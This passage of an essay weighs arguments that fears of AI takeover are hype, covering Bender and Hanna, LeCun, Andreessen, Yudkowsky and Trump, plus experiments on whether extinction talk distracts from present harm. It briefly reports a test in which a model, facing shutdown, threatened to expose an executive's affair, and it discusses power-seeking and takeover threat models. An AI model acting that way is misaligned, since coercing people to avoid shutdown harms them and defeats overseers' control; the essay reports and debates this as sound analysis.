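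Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded that summer in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. They called all-powerful machines that go rogue a "fantasy", and accused companies of using it to misdirect regulators. Combined with the reply to the pause letter, their case is roughly this:

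1. Language models only mimic the text they learned from.
2. A mimic has no aims of its own and no general ability.
3. So a takeover by AI is a fantasy.
4. The fantasy serves AI companies, because it makes their products look powerful.
5. It also distracts people from the harm that these products already do.
6. So regulators should set it aside and deal with the present harm.

The comparisons support only the first two premises, which are about language models. Premise 3 is about AI in general, though anyone who accepts that a language model is like a parrot, which repeats, or a Magic 8 Ball, which plans nothing, will find it easy to believe. The pause letter's warning was about future systems more powerful than GPT-4. To dismiss it, one would need to show that those systems will have the same limits, even if developers build them differently.

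Premises 4 and 5 don't depend on the comparisons, and could be true even if the danger were real. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglars, even though burglars exist. Ministers who spend a month on one danger have less time for others, whether or not that danger is real.

Premise 3 also has support that does not depend on mimicry. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, an article in Vox, describes the view that AI is "normal technology". On this view, AI will matter as much as electricity or the Internet did, and society will adapt to it with safety research and sensible rules. This could be right or wrong whether or not language models understand what they write, so the comparisons give it little support.

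### *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna made the argument at greatest length in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a 2023 US Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the number a fantasy and say that talking about it is "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies and distracts them from daily harm.

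They contrast these estimates with harm that automated systems have already done. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a search of 49 million photographs matched his driving licence to a security video of someone else. In 2023, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent eleven hours in custody after a similar false match. Other examples in the book include apps that turn photographs of schoolgirls into pornography and an Israeli system that rapidly expanded the list of targets in Gaza.

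These harms are serious and have real victims. They don't depend on whether language models are parrots, though, because none of the systems involved is a language model. The cases are a good argument for regulating facial recognition and deepfakes, but they don't show that other dangers are imaginary.

Estimates of p(doom) that range from 0 to 90% suggest that nobody has a reliable way to calculate it, but they don't justify treating the probability as zero. Bender and Hanna need a further argument for that, and *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, quotes the ones they offer in a later chapter. They write that AI has no precise definition and that there is no solid evidence that research is on a path towards general intelligence. The review replies that one can't avoid an explosion by pointing out that the word "explosion" is hard to define. It also objects to their summary of the doom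 scenario, in which machines become "sentient" enough to have their own interests. An AI that pursues a long-term plan could kill people without being conscious.

The review is right on both points, but its own case also has weaknesses. It calls Bender and Hanna inconsistent for saying both that AI will replace workers and that it does not work well. The two claims are compatible, because an employer can replace good workers with a bad product. Hanna and Bender had already described companies that laid people off and then rehired them at lower pay to correct the machine's output.

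In the KQED podcast interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of the same coin. She says both groups believe that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill us or solve our problems. This description fits some executives, who warn of extinction from the systems they are building, but it doesn't fit the pause letter, because people who thought AI was inevitable would have no reason to ask for a moratorium.

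### Who gains from the fear?

The philosopher Émile Torres described some of the history behind premise 4 in an interview for Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres said that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour, that billionaires had believed them, and that companies had started to build it before the same people took fright at the speed of progress. Musk is a fair example, since he co-founded OpenAI and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021.

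*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment that followed ChatGPT. Investors became interested because people could use it and see what it did, and fears of extinction grew because development had sped up. On this account, the hype and the fear have a common cause, and neither produced the other. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could be a distraction if it is abstract, concerns only future systems and openly plays down current harm. It adds that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could have the same effect.

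Both accounts probably contain some truth. A warning from a company's chief executive also advertises the power of its product. The pause letter is harder to explain as marketing, because its signatories asked the companies to stop training their most valuable products.

Ted Chiang had made a different argument about motives in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, years before he wrote about the blurry JPEG. He discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that a technology company that pursues growth at any cost already behaves this way, and suggested that executives fear such a machine because they imagine it would act as they do. In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which executives can hire to take the blame for decisions they already want to make, such as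 layoffs.

Neither essay's argument depends on the blurry JPEG analogy. A more capable AI would serve a ruthless company better, so Chiang's worry gets stronger as the models improve. The 2017 essay can even support the view that AI risk is real, because if companies already pursue one goal to destructive lengths, it is easier to believe they will build machines that do the same.

### The same conclusion with the opposite politics

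Yann LeCun also thinks that fears of a takeover are absurd. He regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level AI, but his main argument about safety concerns motives. In his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, he said it is a fallacy to think that an intelligent system will want to take over. He argued that humans want to dominate because evolution made them a social species, and that engineers need not build that drive into a machine. LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive eventually, so he can't base his case for safety only on the limits of language models.

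A common reply is that a system may seek power without any drive to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. LeCun answers that engineers can build limits into the goals themselves. Whether they can do so reliably is a question for safety research, and the parrot analogy doesn't help answer it.

The investor Marc Andreessen based his argument more on the nature of machines. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive and want things than a toaster. He divided those who call for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The terms come from Prohibition in the United States, when both groups welcomed the ban on alcohol. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are executives who want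 the government to protect them from competitors.

| | Why a takeover is implausible | Who gains from the fear | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender, Gebru and Hanna | The models do not understand or reason | AI companies that want to look powerful | For strict rules on data, labour and accountability |
| LeCun | Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | Companies that want to shut out openly available models | Against rules on research |
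| Andreessen | A machine is not alive and wants nothing | Companies that want protection from competitors | Against most new rules |

All of them accept premises 3 and 4 but draw opposite conclusions about policy. Bender and Hanna think that talk of extinction protects companies from regulation, whereas Andreessen thinks it leads to regulation. Both could be right about different companies. But someone who accepts that the fear is hype still has to decide whether to regulate, and the comparisons are no help with that decision.

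Optimists about AI also opposed the pause. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called the proposal ill-advised in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter in the company's newsletter. In the same letter, he regretted that "doomers" had been better than optimists at telling the story of AI.

### Harm without understanding

The most direct reply to premise 2 is that a system can do harm without understanding anything. In 2017, the computer worm WannaCry, which understood nothing, locked hospitals across England out of their files. This was not a takeover, since a worm only follows its programming, but it shows that danger depends on what a system can do and what it is connected to. To pose the kind of danger described in the pause letter, a system would also have to steer towards some outcome and find ways around obstacles.

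Stuart Russell had used the phrase "randomized parrots" himself when he signed the pause letter, so he evidently thought a mimic could be dangerous. A person can believe that GPT-4 mostly parrots and still worry about its successors, or about what people will let it do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, attacked premise 1 instead. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a LessWrong post of April 2023, he argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Imagine a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. To write one line, the author only has to multiply 7,907 by 7,919, which gives 62,615,533. To predict what follows 62,615,533, a model must find the two factors, which is much harder. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement even after a model is as clever as the people who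 wrote the text.

Yudkowsky admitted that GPT would fail at this with large primes. His argument is about what training rewards, and models don't always learn the skills that training rewards. The network that predicted the motion of planets, for example, did not learn Newton's law. But he refutes the idea that a system trained on human text can never do more than humans did. The theorems that models proved in 2026 support him more directly.

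Bender has kept to the argument as the systems have changed. Bender and Hanna (2026) respond to a panel on existential risk in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Senator Bernie Sanders had held the panel the week before. One of the panellists, David Krueger, said the worry was about autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that an agent is a "synthetic text extruding machine" that someone has connected to other software, "so that you can have random actions taken in the world".

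This accurately describes how the system is connected, but its actions are not random. An agent acting at random could not fix a bug in a large program. If the actions were random, connecting such a machine to email or a power station would be a terrible idea, so the description is itself a reason for concern.

Tegmark also told the panel about an experiment in which a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found evidence of his affair in the company's email, and threatened to expose him. Bender called this interactive fiction and said that Anthropic had given Claude a story and Claude had produced tokens that fitted it. She is right that the researchers invented the company and the emails, and the test can't show how often a model would do this in real life. But an agent acts by producing tokens. If the same tokens go to a real email program, a real person gets the threat,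 whether or not the model was continuing a story.

Bender and her co-authors did not always treat mimicry as harmless. In their 2021 paper, they warned that applications that "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison 2023). They meant harm to society and to particular groups, not extinction, but the warning makes little sense if a good mimic has no effect on the world.

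Gyges argues that the parrot analogy also hinders the causes its authors care about. If the essays models write were no good, it would not matter that students can have a model write theirs. The Chinese government uses models trained on minority languages to monitor ethnic minorities, and anyone who thinks such systems can't work has no reason to oppose similar plans elsewhere. Gyges adds that people who believe the models are useless may simply wait for the hype to pass.

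This is a strong point about surveillance and cheating, where the harm comes from systems that work, but systems also do harm when they fail. Robert Williams went to jail because a system failed, and a model that invents medical advice is dangerous for the same reason. Regulators have to know which kind of harm to expect, because better accuracy reduces the harm from failures and can increase the harm from systems that work. With the parrot analogy in mind, people notice the failures and find it harder to take the successes seriously.

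### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Premise 5 is a claim about people, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, while the remaining participants read none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harm such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how likely various effects of AI were and how much they would matter.

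The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
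| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of it should fall. Only one rating fell, in the second experiment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people more worried about immediate harm as well. Whatever they had read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

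This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. It can't settle the political form. Participants saw five headlines once, while the public has read such stories for years. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a parliament has limited time to divide among issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

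The evidence on institutions is mostly anecdotal. *Big bang, low bar* notes that AI risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by 2023, and that the editors of *Nature* wanted people to stop talking about a future doomsday. On the podcast, Bender complained that Schumer had devoted an entire forum to the subject, but his other eight forums were about other things. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing at his panel, but he had evidently not dropped the subject of labour. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, had recently attended a press conference he held with union leaders, which she found excellent apart from a few remarks about doom.

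### How people picture chatbots

Many people already seem to think language models are simpler than they are, whereas the hype argument also assumes that the public overestimates them and that a humbler comparison would correct this. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prepared replies. Both mechanisms are simpler than a language model. The comparison to autocomplete would give these people a more accurate picture, because they would at least learn that the program composes its answers and that nobody has checked them.

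In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over about a year. Common ones included a tool, a brain and a thief. The metaphors became warmer and more humanlike over that period, and they helped predict how much people trusted AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). They had 260 people work with what seemed to be a chatbot and varied only its description, for example by comparing it to a toddler or a trained professional. The replies were written by people who didn't know which description each participant had seen. Participants who expected less competence rated the system more highly and were more willing to cooperate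 with it. In a separate test, however, people who hadn't yet used the systems were more attracted to those that sounded competent.

So a deflationary comparison may make people less likely to try a chatbot but more impressed if they do, which is not what Bender and Hanna want from it. Neither study used the parrot, autocomplete or JPEG comparisons, and neither covered extinction, so their effect on people's fears is still unknown.

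### From distraction to hoax

Politicians took up parts of the argument early. In 2024, a committee of the UK House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The committee's position is more careful than premise 3 and rests on a judgement about probabilities.

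Officials in Donald Trump's second administration mostly used premise 4. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that when a large company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. This is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. It implies that Anthropic's warnings are insincere or self-serving, but it does not depend on Anthropic's models being weak.

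Trump went further on 14 September 2026, writing in a series of posts that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

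None of these statements depends on a view of how language models work. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster", mocked the idea of robots marching into cities, and compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects. Unlike Bender, who compares language models to parrots, he was comparing two groups of people who issue warnings. He came closest to the older argument when he asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated (Stan 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). That question is about motives, and one could ask it even if the technology were very powerful.

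Experiments on language models are therefore unlikely to change this form of the argument. Someone who believes that warnings about AI are a conspiracy can accept that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and even take it as a reason to build more data centres. Trump also applied the word "hoax" to "all other things bad", which would include the false arrests, stolen work and surveillance that Bender and Gebru wanted governments to regulate.
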